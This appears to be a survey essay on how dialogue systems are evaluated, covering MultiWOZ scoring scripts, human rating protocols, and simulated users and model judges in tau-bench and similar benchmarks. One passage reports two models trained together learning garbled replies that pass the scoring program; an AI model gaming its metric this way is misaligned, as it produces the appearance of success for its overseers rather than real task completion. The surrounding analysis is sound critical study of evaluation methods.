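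The dataset's maintainers keep a public table of results. An early copy by Budzianowski lists only two systems for generating replies from a conversation, the 2018 baseline and LaRL. By 2021 the table had many more, with self-reported scores in separate columns for versions 2.0 and 2.1. Only two of the ten end-to-end systems had scores in both columns. UBAR had the highest Inform rate of the ten, but its developers had calculated that figure from correct dialogue states. The table also listed DAMD's end-to-end BLEU score as 18.6. Its published score was 16.6, and 18.6 is its score in the easier setting with correct dialogue states, so somebody probably copied the wrong number.

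The maintainers later adopted the standard script, according to *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2022). The paper takes its scores for AuGPT, SOLOIST and UBAR from the website, and these match the rescored figures. Its own best system had a combined score of 98.6.

Sun, Bao and colleagues scored BORT with both an older script, which they used to match earlier papers, and the standard one:

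| BORT | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older script | 93.8 | 85.8 | 18.5 | 108.3 |
| Standard script | 85.5 | 77.4 | 17.9 | 99.4 |

Switching from the older script to the standard one lowered BORT's combined score by 8.9 points, more than the 6.5 points its new training methods had added over the team's own baseline. SUMBT+LaRL, the strongest earlier system under the older script, had a combined score of 106.7. Comparing that with BORT's standard score would put BORT seven points behind, although it led by 1.6 when both were scored with the older script.

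BORT's 99.4 and the 98.6 of Liu, Ou and colleagues both come from the standard script, so they are the same kind of score. But BORT was trained on version 2.0, while the other team used 2.1 after removing some wrong values and correcting spelling errors themselves. The 0.8-point gap is too small to credit to either system's design. Liu, Ou and colleagues also had to use a different program to test their system in live conversation with a simulated user, because the standard script works only on recorded conversations.

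### MultiWOZ with large language models

Researchers still test systems on MultiWOZ in 2026, and some still use the old metrics. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) reports Inform, Success, BLEU and the combined score. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes a method that gives ChatGPT a written outline of the task without training it on MultiWOZ conversations. Its Success score was about 30 points higher than those of methods that gave ChatGPT a few example conversations. The paper reports results on versions 2.0 and 2.2 side by side, and it takes the 2.2 scores of SOLOIST and two other trained systems from another paper.

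*Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports 100 for both Inform and Success. Crowdworkers make mistakes, so a system can reasonably score higher than the clerks' 93.7 and 90.9, but the metrics can't measure any improvement beyond 100. The paper also leaves BLEU out of its combined score and uses the average of Inform and Success. This does little harm, because readers can calculate the same average for older systems.

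In other recent papers the names of the scores have changed meaning. *DyBBT* (2025) follows what it calls the "standard MultiWOZ evaluation protocol", but defines Inform as the share of requested details that the system provided:

$$\text{Inform} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here *TP* counts the details that the user requested and the system gave, and *FN* counts those it left out. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant's phone number and postcode. A system that recommends an unsuitable restaurant and gives both details fails the usual Inform test, but scores 100% here because the formula doesn't check the restaurant. A system that recommends the right restaurant but gives neither detail passes the usual test and scores 0% here. So *DyBBT*'s Inform rate is closer to the part of the usual Success rate that checks requested details than to the usual Inform rate.

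*SpeakRL* (2025) and *MAC* (2025) both use version 2.4 and have a language model judge whether the system's final response meets every requirement in the user's goal. Both report the average Success rate over five runs, but *MAC* also reports the best of the five. If the standard deviation across runs is two points, the best of five will on average be about 2.3 points higher than the mean, so only *MAC*'s average is suitable for comparison with other papers.

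*TRACER* (2026), which predicts early on whether a conversation will fail, defines success differently again. It counts a hotel, restaurant or train conversation as successful only if it includes at least one confirmed booking. That may be a sensible label for recorded conversations, but unlike the usual Success score, it doesn't require the system to have given a phone number or postcode.

In *Lost with a Map* (2026), a language model talks to a simulated user for up to 30 turns, and a program called MultiWozEvaluator checks whether the task succeeded. All the methods share the same simulator, database and scoring, so the comparison within the paper is sound. But its Success rates come from new conversations, so they can't be compared directly with rates calculated on the 1,000 recorded ones.

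Even the size of the test set varies. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses 154 MultiWOZ test dialogues instead of the full 1,000. At a Success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about seven points either way with 154 dialogues and about three with 1,000. Many of the gaps between leading systems on MultiWOZ have been smaller than seven points.

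## Human ratings under different protocols

Human ratings, which researchers use to check automatic metrics, also depend on many choices about how to collect them. Two teams can ask people to rate the same quality of the same chatbot and get different scores, and papers often leave out the details that would explain the difference.

### The choices behind a score

People can judge a dialogue system by talking to it or by reading its replies. Of the 20 open-domain papers that Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 had raters read replies and two had them talk to the system, including one that did both. Raters who read usually see a single reply to a recorded opening. This is cheap, but they can't tell from one reply whether a system repeats itself, forgets what the user said or recovers from a misunderstanding. Finch and Choi also argue that a reader can only guess how satisfied the user was.

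Raters who talk to a system need instructions, which shape the conversation. In the study by Smith and colleagues, crowdworkers played a character described in two sentences, always opened with "Hi!", and stopped after six messages from each side. Six messages are too few to test long-term memory. Workers who try to provoke a chatbot will have very different conversations from workers who try to get to know it.

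Researchers have to decide whether people score each reply or the whole conversation. Smith and colleagues collected both kinds of score from the same workers. Scores for later replies predicted the overall rating better than scores for early ones did, possibly because workers remembered the end best. So a chatbot that starts badly and finishes well might get a better overall rating than one that does the reverse.

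Human raters can score a dialogue system or choose between two. Raters differ on what a score of 4 out of 5 means, and the first system they see can influence their standard. Choosing between two systems avoids much of this problem, but the result describes a system only relative to the one it was compared with.

How much the question matters depends on the rest of the protocol. Smith and colleagues asked workers which chatbot they would prefer to talk to, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. All three questions gave similar results when workers chose between two replies. But when workers judged one chatbot at a time, with all three questions on the screen together, they called 70% of the standard BlenderBot's replies human-like and only 44% interesting. Seeing the questions together may have helped them distinguish the qualities.

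The raters may be crowdworkers, experts or ordinary users. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts and crowdworkers could agree on which model was better, but the experts agreed more with one another and saw bigger differences between the models. People who choose to use a public chatbot probably have the most natural conversations. But what they want from it may have little to do with what the researchers are studying, and another laboratory can't easily repeat the experiment.

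### Fluency on four scales

Of the nine papers in Finch and Choi's survey that rated fluency, two used a scale from 0 to 2, two used 0 to 3, four used 1 to 5, and one used 1 to 10. The obvious way to compare them is to stretch every scale to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

Rescaling ratings to a 0–1 range turns both a 1.5 on a 0–2 scale and a 4 on a 1–5 scale into 0.75, but this assumes that raters spread their judgements over both scales in the same way. Suppose half of system A's replies are perfectly fluent and half are slightly awkward, while all of system B's are slightly awkward. A rater can give a slightly awkward reply a 4 on the 1–5 scale, but a strict rater gives it a 1 on the 0–2 scale, which has nothing between 1 and 2. If A is rated on the 0–2 scale and B on the 1–5 scale,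 both can average 0.75 after rescaling, even though A is more fluent.

| | Average on 0–2 | Rescaled | Average on 1–5 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| System B | 1.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

If one paper tests A on the short scale and another tests B on the long one, both systems get 0.75, although A would score higher than B on either scale. A lenient rater who gives slightly awkward replies a 2 would distort the comparison in the other direction. Researchers could work out how to convert between the scales by having the same people rate the same replies on both, but then they might as well rate both systems on one scale.

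The papers also asked raters different questions. Luo and colleagues asked whether each sentence was grammatical, while raters for a paper on empathetic chatbots judged whether the reply was understandable. "Me want pizza" is understandable but not grammatical. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, reviewed 105 papers from 2016 to 2020 and judged that nearly half of the fluency ratings measured grammar or naturalness instead.

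In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues studied the same problem in natural language generation, the wider field of programs that write text. They searched 578 papers from the field's main conferences between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 with a human evaluation, 21 of them on generating dialogue replies. The 165 papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. Nine of the researchers read the papers and grouped the evaluations by what they seemed to measure, which reduced the 204 names used in the papers to 71 distinct qualities.

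"Fluency" had 15 meanings, more than any other term. Some papers used it for grammar, some for readability, some for how human the text seemed, and others for combinations of these. (The published list repeats one combination, so the real number may be 14.) "Readability" had ten meanings and "coherence" eight. In 50 cases, the question to raters combined several qualities, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. Raters may weigh these qualities differently, so the answers are hard to interpret.

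Howcroft and colleagues tested their own consistency on ten other papers and found that it was low. Among the five researchers who agreed best with the rest, agreement on which quality a paper had measured was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the type of task was 0.71. The count of 15 is therefore only approximate. The difficulty was partly due to missing information, since the papers omitted the definition of the quality in 279 of the 478 evaluations and the question to raters in 311. Reading one paper took 25 to 30 minutes even after the team had settled its rules. Since specialists who read that carefully often disagreed on what a rating measured, an ordinary reader comparing two fluency scores has little chance of knowing whether they measure the same thing.

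### A reader and the users on the same 100 conversations

Finch and Choi also checked whether someone who reads a conversation rates it as the user did. They took 100 conversations that their chatbot had with the public in the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams. Users had rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and the sample has 20 at each rating. One of the two researchers, who had more than three years' experience in dialogue research, then read and rated all 100.

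They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of conversations on which the two ratings match and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.13, which corresponds to about 30 matches in 100 conversations. Chance would give 20, because the users' ratings are spread evenly over five values. When Finch and Choi only distinguished low ratings (1 or 2) from high ones, kappa was 0.22, which corresponds to about 60 matches in 100, when chance would give 49.

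| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expert | 36 | 20 | 13 | 28 | 3 |

The expert was stricter and gave only three conversations a 5. Finch and Choi see this as preliminary support for the view that outsiders can't accurately infer how a conversation felt to the user.

Other explanations are possible because the study had only one expert, who was also one of the authors. Each user rated one conversation by their own standards, so two users would probably have disagreed about the same conversation too. Having several expert readers would have helped to separate these effects. If they had agreed with one another but not with the users, the likely cause would be the difference between reading a conversation and taking part in it, whereas disagreement among the readers as well might be due to the 1–5 scale or to taste. The usual form of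 the five-point kappa also treats a 4 against a 5 as the same level of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. But that can't explain the low agreement on high and low ratings, so a paper that used readers and a paper that asked users could easily reach different conclusions about how good this chatbot was.

The study also suggests that the apparent importance of a quality depends on who gives the overall rating. The expert scored how relevant the replies were in each conversation. Relevance averaged 1.94 in conversations the expert rated 1 overall and 3.89 in those the expert rated 4. When the conversations were grouped by the users' overall ratings instead, the averages were 2.20 and 3.40. The difference may be larger with the expert's ratings partly because a person who gives both scores lets a general impression influence each of them.

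### Five protocols on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues used five protocols to compare the standard BlenderBot with three variants: one without a minimum reply length, one with 90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion, and one without training on dialogue data. The table shows how often the standard version was judged to sound more human, so 50% means no difference. For the protocols in which workers saw only one chatbot, they repeatedly drew ratings of the two chatbots at random and counted how often the standard version's were higher.

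| What the workers did | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at each turn | 79% | 54% | 93% |
| Chose between two finished human–chatbot conversations | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Chose between two conversations that chatbots had with themselves | 83% | 55% | 61% |
| Marked each reply of one chatbot | 52% | 52% | 62% |
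| Rated one chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end | 59% | 66% | 73% |

The version without dialogue training gave replies that made less sense in context. Smith and colleagues think this was more obvious to workers who had just written the previous message than to people reading a finished conversation. Differences in reply length, however, are easier to notice when two chatbots appear side by side than when raters see one at a time.

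The small differences in the table mean little. Each figure in the first row comes from only about 40 conversations, so the margin of error around 54% is about 15 points either way. But the gap between 93% and 54% in the last column is far too large to be due to chance.

Two papers with the same votes could report results 12 points apart, depending on how they count them. The 81% mentioned earlier for the standard BlenderBot against the version without dialogue training counts every vote on an individual reply. Leaving out the first reply, which is usually a greeting, raised this to 84%. Smith and colleagues also counted each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot got more votes in it, which gave 93%. A worker who prefers A's reply in four turns out of five counts as 80% for A by the first method and 100% by the last.

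Smith and colleagues treat a protocol as better if it shows a bigger win for the standard BlenderBot, which they expected to be the best model. They also chose the counting methods that separated the models most. This is a reasonable way to measure a protocol's sensitivity, but a sensitive protocol isn't necessarily valid. If workers prefer longer replies when they see two together, side-by-side comparison will reliably favor longer replies, whether or not they make for a better conversation.

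Voting at each turn also changes the conversation. The reply the worker prefers becomes the next turn, so both chatbots share one conversation. If a chatbot tends to wander off topic, its opponent's better replies keep bringing the conversation back, and some of the wandering chatbot's faults may never appear.

### Ratings that repeat, and labels instead of ratings

Human ratings can be repeatable. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) describes a method in which people rate live conversations they have just had, so they know the whole history and need no reference response. When the researchers repeated their own experiment, the correlation between the results was 0.969, much higher than is usual for human ratings. This is good evidence against the claim that live conversation is too variable to measure.

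But a correlation ignores any shift that affects all the scores equally. Suppose three chatbots score 60, 70 and 80 in one experiment and 50, 60 and 70 in a repeat. The correlation is a perfect 1. A new chatbot that scores 65 in the repeat is better than the middle one, which scored 60 there, but it looks worse when compared with the middle one's original 70. So even with a method this reliable, researchers should rate the older systems again. The test also involved the same team repeating its own work, and another team may recruit different people.

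Finch and colleagues tested yes-or-no labels against 1–5 ratings. Their method, ABC-Eval, scores each behaviour, such as self-contradiction, by the share of replies that show it. This share has a clear unit, unlike a rating of 4 for consistency. It still depends on the conversations, since a chatbot has more chances to contradict itself in a long one.

The labels are also more useful for finding what is wrong with a system. Irrelevant replies, contradictions, failures of common sense and poor emotional understanding were common in the chatbots of the time and had a large effect on quality. But Finch and colleagues think a simple rating of the whole conversation may still be the cheapest and most robust way to measure overall quality, and they recommend using the labels in addition to it.

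Smith and colleagues were less impressed by end-of-conversation ratings, because these varied more between batches of data than the results of other methods. Each conversation yields only one such rating, so they had only about 68 per score, compared with several hundred for the other methods. Both findings could be right if end-of-conversation ratings are informative but need many conversations to become stable.

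### Human evaluation in 2026

Recent papers still differ on all of these choices:

| Paper | Who took part | What they did | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Proactive Information Probing* | 6 participants | Talked to customer service chatbots | Coherence and satisfaction, 1–5 |
| *METRO* | 5 people | Haggled with a buyer or listened to a charity appeal | Success, number of turns, sale price |
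| *SpokenUS* | 10 evaluators | Judged 20 dialogues, at least three people each | Three qualities, 1–5 |
| *GrowLoop* | 3 domain experts | Judged 712 single replies | One score, 0–2 |

In *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that answer customers' questions while trying to collect information from them. Each participant had five conversations with every system, and the tasks were the same for all systems. This is a good design because a strict participant is strict with every system. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the new system beat its closest rival on satisfaction by 4.90 to 3.19 on one set of questions and by 4.69 to 4.50 on the other. If ratings vary by about a point between conversations, 30 conversations give an average accurate to within about 0.4. The first gap is well outside that margin and the second is inside it.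 The participants were playing customers, so their satisfaction may not match that of people with a real problem.

*METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether the agent got the donation or the deal, how many turns it took, and the price, instead of using rating scales. Outcomes like these are easier to compare between papers than opinions, but they still depend on the participants, some of whom are harder to persuade than others. This study had only five human participants, alongside 200 simulated users per task. In the haggling task, the new agent succeeded with human participants 48.3% of the time and its nearest rival 46.7%. Nearly all the published rates for human participants are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 conversations per system. If so, the new agent's lead in haggling is one conversation, 29 successes to 28.

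In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) had evaluators rate programs that play the user in spoken conversations. The new program averaged 4.06 out of 5 and the best alternative 3.18. The researchers picked the 20 rated dialogues from those in which the program had conveyed everything it was supposed to, so the ratings don't cover its failures.

A score on a 1–5 scale means little by itself, as a separate check in the same paper shows. Three other raters scored how natural the voices sounded in recordings of real people and in synthetic versions, and the averages were between 3.88 and 3.99. The program's 4.06 doesn't mean that it is more natural than a human being, because the raters were different and the 4.06 covers other qualities as well as the voice.

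### Standard questions, datasheets and paired comparison

The most direct remedy is for everyone to ask raters the same questions. Finch and Choi proposed eight qualities with definitions, and Liang and Li proposed five, after sorting much the same literature differently. Finch and Choi treat "appropriateness" as another name for relevance, while Liang and Li put it with overall quality. Finch and Choi also treat fluency as a matter of grammar, which Liang and Li call a misuse of the word. Howcroft and colleagues say that their 71 qualities aren't a ready-made standard either, and they want standard definitions to build on other fields, such as the long history of research on readability. An organisation or a popular shared task will probably have to settle the matter, since there is no obvious way to show that one list is right.

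Even if papers asked raters the same questions, the rest of their protocols could still differ. Smith and colleagues found that changing the protocol usually shifted the results of paired comparisons more than changing the question did. When workers voted at each turn, BlenderBot beat the version without dialogue training 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the question. When they compared finished conversations, it won 54% to 70% of the time.

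Other researchers focus on reporting. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, proposed a classification system for human evaluations because current standards leave it unclear which ones are comparable. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, turned this idea into a form that researchers complete for each experiment. Its five sections use multiple-choice questions where possible, so that readers can compare two experiments item by item. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 questions based on the datasheet, including who the evaluators are, what training they get, what they see and how the researchers process the responses. Researchers can answer most of these before the study begins, which would stop a team from trying several ways of counting votes and reporting the most flattering one. The datasheet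 is now in version 3.0, and organisers of reproduction studies use it regularly.

A datasheet for human ratings works roughly like SacreBLEU's signature for BLEU. Readers can use it to check whether two scores come from the same procedure, but not to convert one score into the other. Even two experiments with identical datasheets could give different scores, as when the ratings collected by Smith and colleagues changed from day to day. The datasheet is still worth completing, because without it readers often can't tell whether two scores can be compared.

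Paired comparison handles day-to-day changes in workers' strictness because any change affects both systems. But the number of pairs grows quickly, and ten systems make 45. Comparing one pair on one question took Smith and colleagues' workers about six hours, so comparing all 45 would take about 270 hours. Rating ten chatbots one at a time on all three questions would take about 44 hours. Researchers can skip some pairs and work out the ranking from the rest, as public sites that rank chatbots by visitors' votes do. A preference also doesn't show whether either system is good enough to use.

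### When raters really do disagree

In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement between raters is genuine, whereas all of the remedies above treat it mainly as a fault to reduce. Their three experts independently scored 712 replies as fatally flawed (0), poor (1) or good (2), according to how human-like each was as conversation. All three gave the same score to only 364 replies (51%). They disagreed mostly about style, what the user was feeling, and whether to offer advice. One rater might find a short reply cold while another appreciates its restraint, and Lin and colleagues think neither is wrong. They therefore require their automatic judge to match the experts only where the experts were unanimous, and elsewhere accept any reasonable score.

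The argument is convincing for tone and much less so for facts. Whether a chatbot contradicted itself isn't a matter of taste, and if raters disagree about it, one of them has probably missed something. A split vote could come from either a difference in taste or a mistake. Asking the same people again some weeks later could help distinguish the two, because raters with a real preference should mostly repeat their scores, while careless ones should not. Raters who broadly agree can also miss something serious. Lin and colleagues describe a reply that gave a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor, and all three experts gave it passing or good scores.

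An average score can hide real disagreement among raters. A chatbot that gets a 1 from everyone and one that gets a 0 from half the raters and a 2 from the other half both average 1.0, but users would have very different experiences with them. Publishing the full distribution of scores would fix this with almost no extra work.

Small panels can also pick the wrong chatbot when users really disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer chatbot A and 40% prefer B. In a panel of three randomly chosen people, the majority will favour B about 35% of the time, even if everyone answers carefully. The chance falls to about 15% with 25 people and 2% with 101. Rewording the question or training the raters would not change these odds, unless the training taught people to ignore their own preferences, in which case the panel would no longer represent the users.

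## Simulated users and model judges

A panel of 101 people picks the more popular chatbot far more reliably than a panel of three, but few teams can pay 101 people every time they change a system. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for just four customer service conversations. Many researchers now use a language model to play the user instead, and may use another to score the conversation afterwards.

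Simulated users are cheap, at 23 cents per conversation in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) and about 6 cents in *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They can also respond to what the system has just written, which a recorded user can't. Older simulated users mostly followed hand-written rules, whereas a language model can play a customer from a short description in plain English. But the researchers choose the model, its instructions and when it stops, and these choices can change a score as much as improving the system would.

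### One conversation in τ-bench

τ-bench tests customer service agents, which are systems that can look up and change records as well as talk. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

In one shop task, the model playing the user receives a hidden instruction to act as Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent sees only the shop's policy, its tools for reading and changing orders, and the customer's messages.

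The simulated customer opens with a request, and the agent replies or uses a tool. They continue until the customer sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions. A program then checks that the agent returned the bottle and changed nothing else in the database, and that its messages contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

In many other tests, a model judge scores the finished conversation using a prompt that describes the qualities to look for and the scale to use. In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026), for example, the judge scores eight things, including whether the user achieved their goal and how well the agent reasoned.

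A paper can choose its own setting at nearly every step, and papers do, even when they use the same family of tasks. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, built on τ²-bench but changed several of its settings:

| Setting | τ-bench | τ²-bench | Jain and Sandhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model playing the user | gpt-4-0613 | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Seven models in turn |
| User's temperature (how much its wording varies between runs) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
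| Number of tasks | 165 | 279 | 375 |
| Runs per task | At least 3 | 4 | 1 |

GPT-4o, the best agent in the 2024 paper, completed 61% of the shop tasks, and GPT-4.1 completed 74% in the 2025 paper. Some of that gain is probably real, but a reader can't tell how much because the simulated customer also changed.

Papers can also combine repeated runs in different ways. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

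$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the final figure is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of four gets 75% for *k* = 1, 50% for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 4. GPT-4o's 61% on the shop tasks fell below 25% at *k* = 8. Both figures describe the same agent, so a paper that reports only one of them can't be set against a paper that reports only the other.

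### The τ family and its customers' mistakes

τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. The agent has to talk the customer through the repair. Newer members of the family are *τ-Knowledge* (2026), in which agents must find what they need in unstructured documents, and a voice version by Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, whose simulated callers have various accents and background noise.

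Simulated customers make mistakes, and some of these make a task impossible. Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations and count the customer's errors:

| Domain | Conversations with any customer error | With an error that prevents success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

A perfect agent would therefore score only about 87% on the airline tasks with that simulated customer. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the customer's tools, which leave less room for invention. In *τ-Knowledge*, only 4 of 194 conversations had such errors. A few percent of impossible conversations will matter more once agents score in the nineties than they did when the best agents scored 60%.

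### MultiWOZ systems in live conversation

In the usual MultiWOZ test, the user's next message comes from a recorded conversation, regardless of what the system has just written. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the system asks what area the user wants to eat in and the user answers "Expensive would be great", because the human clerk in the recording had asked about price.

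They trained a small language model on MultiWOZ to play the tourist. It keeps a list of unfinished goals, writes a message based on them, and removes each goal once it has been dealt with. It stops when the list is empty, the conversation gets too long, or either side says something like goodbye. They then tested three systems with both the recorded and the simulated tourists.

| System | Inform, recorded | Inform, simulated | Success, recorded | Success, simulated |
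|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 91.9 | 95.1 | 82.8 | 92.0 |
| PPTOD | 92.0 | 91.5 | 79.9 | 86.2 |
| MTTOD | 94.3 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |

All three systems had higher Success rates with the simulated tourist, and UBAR overtook MTTOD. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the systems are too close for the order to mean much. Inform hardly changed for PPTOD and MTTOD, so their gains came from giving the details the user asked for. Perhaps the simulated tourist asked again for a missing phone number, since the request would still be on its list. The live test leaves out BLEU because a new conversation has no recorded reply to compare with.

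They also trained MTTOD and the simulated tourist together, rewarding both when a conversation succeeded. Success rose to 97.1, but some replies became barely English, such as "Cote is cb21uf", which gives a restaurant's name and postcode. The two models had learned to produce text that worked for the scoring program and for each other. The result is weak evidence for Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that MultiWOZ may be solved, because nobody tested whether the system does as well with a simulated tourist it hasn't trained with.

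These figures can't be compared with those in other papers either. UBAR scored 82.8 with recorded users, 12.5 points higher than under Nekvinda and Dušek's standard evaluation script, so Cheng and colleagues apparently used a more lenient script.

### The same agent with different simulated users

Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 τ-bench shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Its success rate fell between those two when GPT-4o or Kimi-K2-Thinking played the customer.

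Jain and Sandhu found larger differences with a newer agent, GPT-5.5:

| Simulated user | Success, shop | Success, airline | Success, average of four domains | Conversations in which the user followed its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 89% | 88% | 80% | 86% |
| Sonnet-4-6 | 85% | 88% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 92% | 78% | 61% |
| Gemma-31B | 76% | 84% | 74% | 85% |
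| Gemma-26B | 73% | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72% | 80% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59% | 64% | 64% | 60% |

If two papers had tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, on the shop tasks, but one had used Gemini-3.5-Flash to simulate the customer and the other GPT-5.4-mini, their scores would have differed by 30 points. Each score comes from a single run per task, but chance could explain only a small part of the gap.

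The simulated customers' most common fault was telling the agent things before it asked. One gave its name and phone number at the start, although its instructions were to wait. This fault changed the success rate by about four points on average, and not always in the same direction, but agents with such customers used fewer tools and asked fewer questions. An agent can therefore pass a conversation that skipped part of the test. According to a model judge, the customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the successful conversations. The judge also missed errors, finding nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 telecom conversations where the customer had failed to perform a required action.

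Early disclosure matters much more when the facts are hard to get. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long banking tasks for business customers, reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 43.3% of tasks when it had to question the simulated customer and on 70.0% when it started with everything the customer knew. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher when they had a written summary and full control instead of a customer.

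The choice of simulator may sometimes have little effect on scores. In *BizAgentBench*, one agent's success rate stayed between 30.7% and 36.0% across four models simulating the customer. These simulated customers follow a strict protocol, answering factual questions first and carrying out the agent's requests one at a time, which may limit how much the models' behavior differs. But with only 50 tasks, run three times each, the test could easily miss a real difference of five points.

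Changing the simulated user can change agents' scores without changing their ranking. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants that make suggestions without being asked. Its simulated users accepted 49.5% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's suggestions when Claude played the user and about 80% when GPT-5-mini or Qwen did, but the four assistants tested ranked the same with all three simulators. So a comparison within one paper may still hold with a different simulator, but a score copied from another paper may not.

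The simulated user's persona also affects the result. Across the eight personas in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector*, which include a budget-conscious and an error-prone customer, the share of conversations that reached their goal varied by 15.8 points. A paper that mostly simulates patient experts will report better results than one that simulates confused beginners. For voice agents, Lee and colleagues found that their spoken simulator, which interrupts and hesitates, lowered performance more than other simulators did.

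### Simulated and real users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with models specially trained to imitate users, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' poor grasp of the instructions rather than greater realism.

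The customers simulated by GPT-4o were easier to deal with than people. They were polite in 49% of their messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of their messages were short, compared with 29% for people. People also gave less information at a time and complained when the agent got something wrong.

Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries talk to a GPT-4o agent about 18 shop tasks. They chose three tasks at each success level from 0% to 100%, based on five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% that the choice of tasks implies for simulated customers. But the agreement is partly luck, because errors in both directions cancelled out. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded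 in 60% of simulated runs. The gap averaged 15.1 points per level.

Some of that gap comes from how the tasks were sorted. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so the agent would have done better on some tasks in the 0% group in a rerun with the same simulator. The difference between groups of people is harder to explain away. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator matched the second group less well.

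Adding a persona doesn't reliably make a simulated user more human. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt using what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares several persona methods on τ²-bench and reports that, with a Llama model, a simulator without a persona came closest to the human success rate of 61%.

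It's also hard to tell a good simulator from a bad one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, for instance by telling them to accept broken work, and checked whether four published methods of grading simulators detected the faults. Three of the methods detected five or six and the fourth detected none. All four missed a simulated user who favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. Their own method detected all ten, but they designed both the faults and the method, so this is only a first test.

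### What changes a model judge's score

The judge model, the prompt, and the part of the conversation the judge is given all affect the score. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, an entry in the DSTC12 competition, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) tried three judge models and several ways of shortening a conversation, and measured how well the scores correlated with human ratings. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.09 between models and 0.12 between versions of the conversation. The researchers chose a different setup for nearly every quality. For empathy, they gave the judge the last 40% of the conversation, and for relevance, a summary and three scored examples. These setups were the best of many on a small set of conversations, so some of them probably came first by luck.

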